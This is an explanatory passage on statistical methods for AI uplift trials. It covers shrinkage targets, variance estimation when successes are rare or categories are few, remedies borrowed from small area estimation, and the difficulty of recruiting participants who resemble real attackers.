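An uplift trial has no automated runs paired with its participants, so the evaluator can use the proxy only to set shrinkage targets. On the leaderboard, using historical difficulty only in this way lowered the MSE by 32%, about two-thirds of the full gain. But historical difficulty summarised the results of 2,200 earlier models on exactly the same task as phi-4. There is no comparable record of people attempting dangerous tasks, and the weaker proxies lowered the MSE by only 10% and 22%.

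A trial also has fewer categories from which to estimate the misfit A. After fitting a level and a slope, 34 task types leave 32 independent gaps, while six harm types leave only four. The relative standard error of the average squared gap is about 25% with 34 task types and 71% with six harm types.

With so few gaps, the evaluator may estimate the misfit as zero. *Rejoinder* (2011), a discussion of shrinkage methods, observes that maximum likelihood often produces full or nearly full shrinkage in models of this kind. Kawano and colleagues avoid this by averaging over many possible values of A, initially assumed to be equally plausible. With one proxy, that calculation gives no answer for fewer than five categories, and with five or six the answer depends heavily on the initial assumption.

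Cross-validation would also work poorly. If a category has 20 attempts, five-fold cross-validation splits them into parts of four. At a true success rate of 5%, 81% of those parts would contain no successes.

When success rates are low, a task type can have no successes even with more attempts. Kawano and colleagues left a task type out of their error figures when all its labels were the same, because its estimated variance was zero. This excluded an average of 0.6 of the 34 task types per sample. If the true success rate were 2% everywhere, a task type with 27 labels would have no successes 58% of the time, so about 20 of the 34 would be excluded. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be more valuable for rare outcomes, but their data don't test this.

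Public-health statisticians have met the same problem in household surveys. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) describes a survey in which 12 of 300 areas had a variance that was missing, zero or close to zero. The remedy was to give each of these areas an imaginary extra cluster of households with the average rate of the surrounding region. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (2026) repairs such variances automatically and finds that the repair can change the conclusions of a study of child malnutrition. *Direct-Assisted Bayesian Unit-level Modeling for Small Area Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence* (McGovern, Wilson and Wakefield, 2024) models the individual responses instead and keeps the local estimates consistent with the more reliable regional ones.

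An evaluator could adapt the first remedy by adding a few imaginary attempts that succeed at the same rate as a broader group, such as all biology tasks. This would give a category with no successes a usable variance, but it would build in the assumption that the category resembles its group.

Participants are harder to sample. Kawano and colleagues could draw a random sample because they had a complete list of questions or ratings, but nobody has a list of potential attackers. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a truly representative group of participants is "probably impossible", and most studies will likely use college students. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, AI company employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know more about the subject.

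Random assignment and smoothing cannot make the participants resemble attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should describe in more detail the kinds of attacker a trial is meant to represent.

Evaluators can also recruit distinct groups and report their results separately, so that readers can look at the group closest to the attacker they are worried about. According to Gupta and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 trial had 50 experts and 50 students. Each group's estimate is noisier than one for all 100 people.
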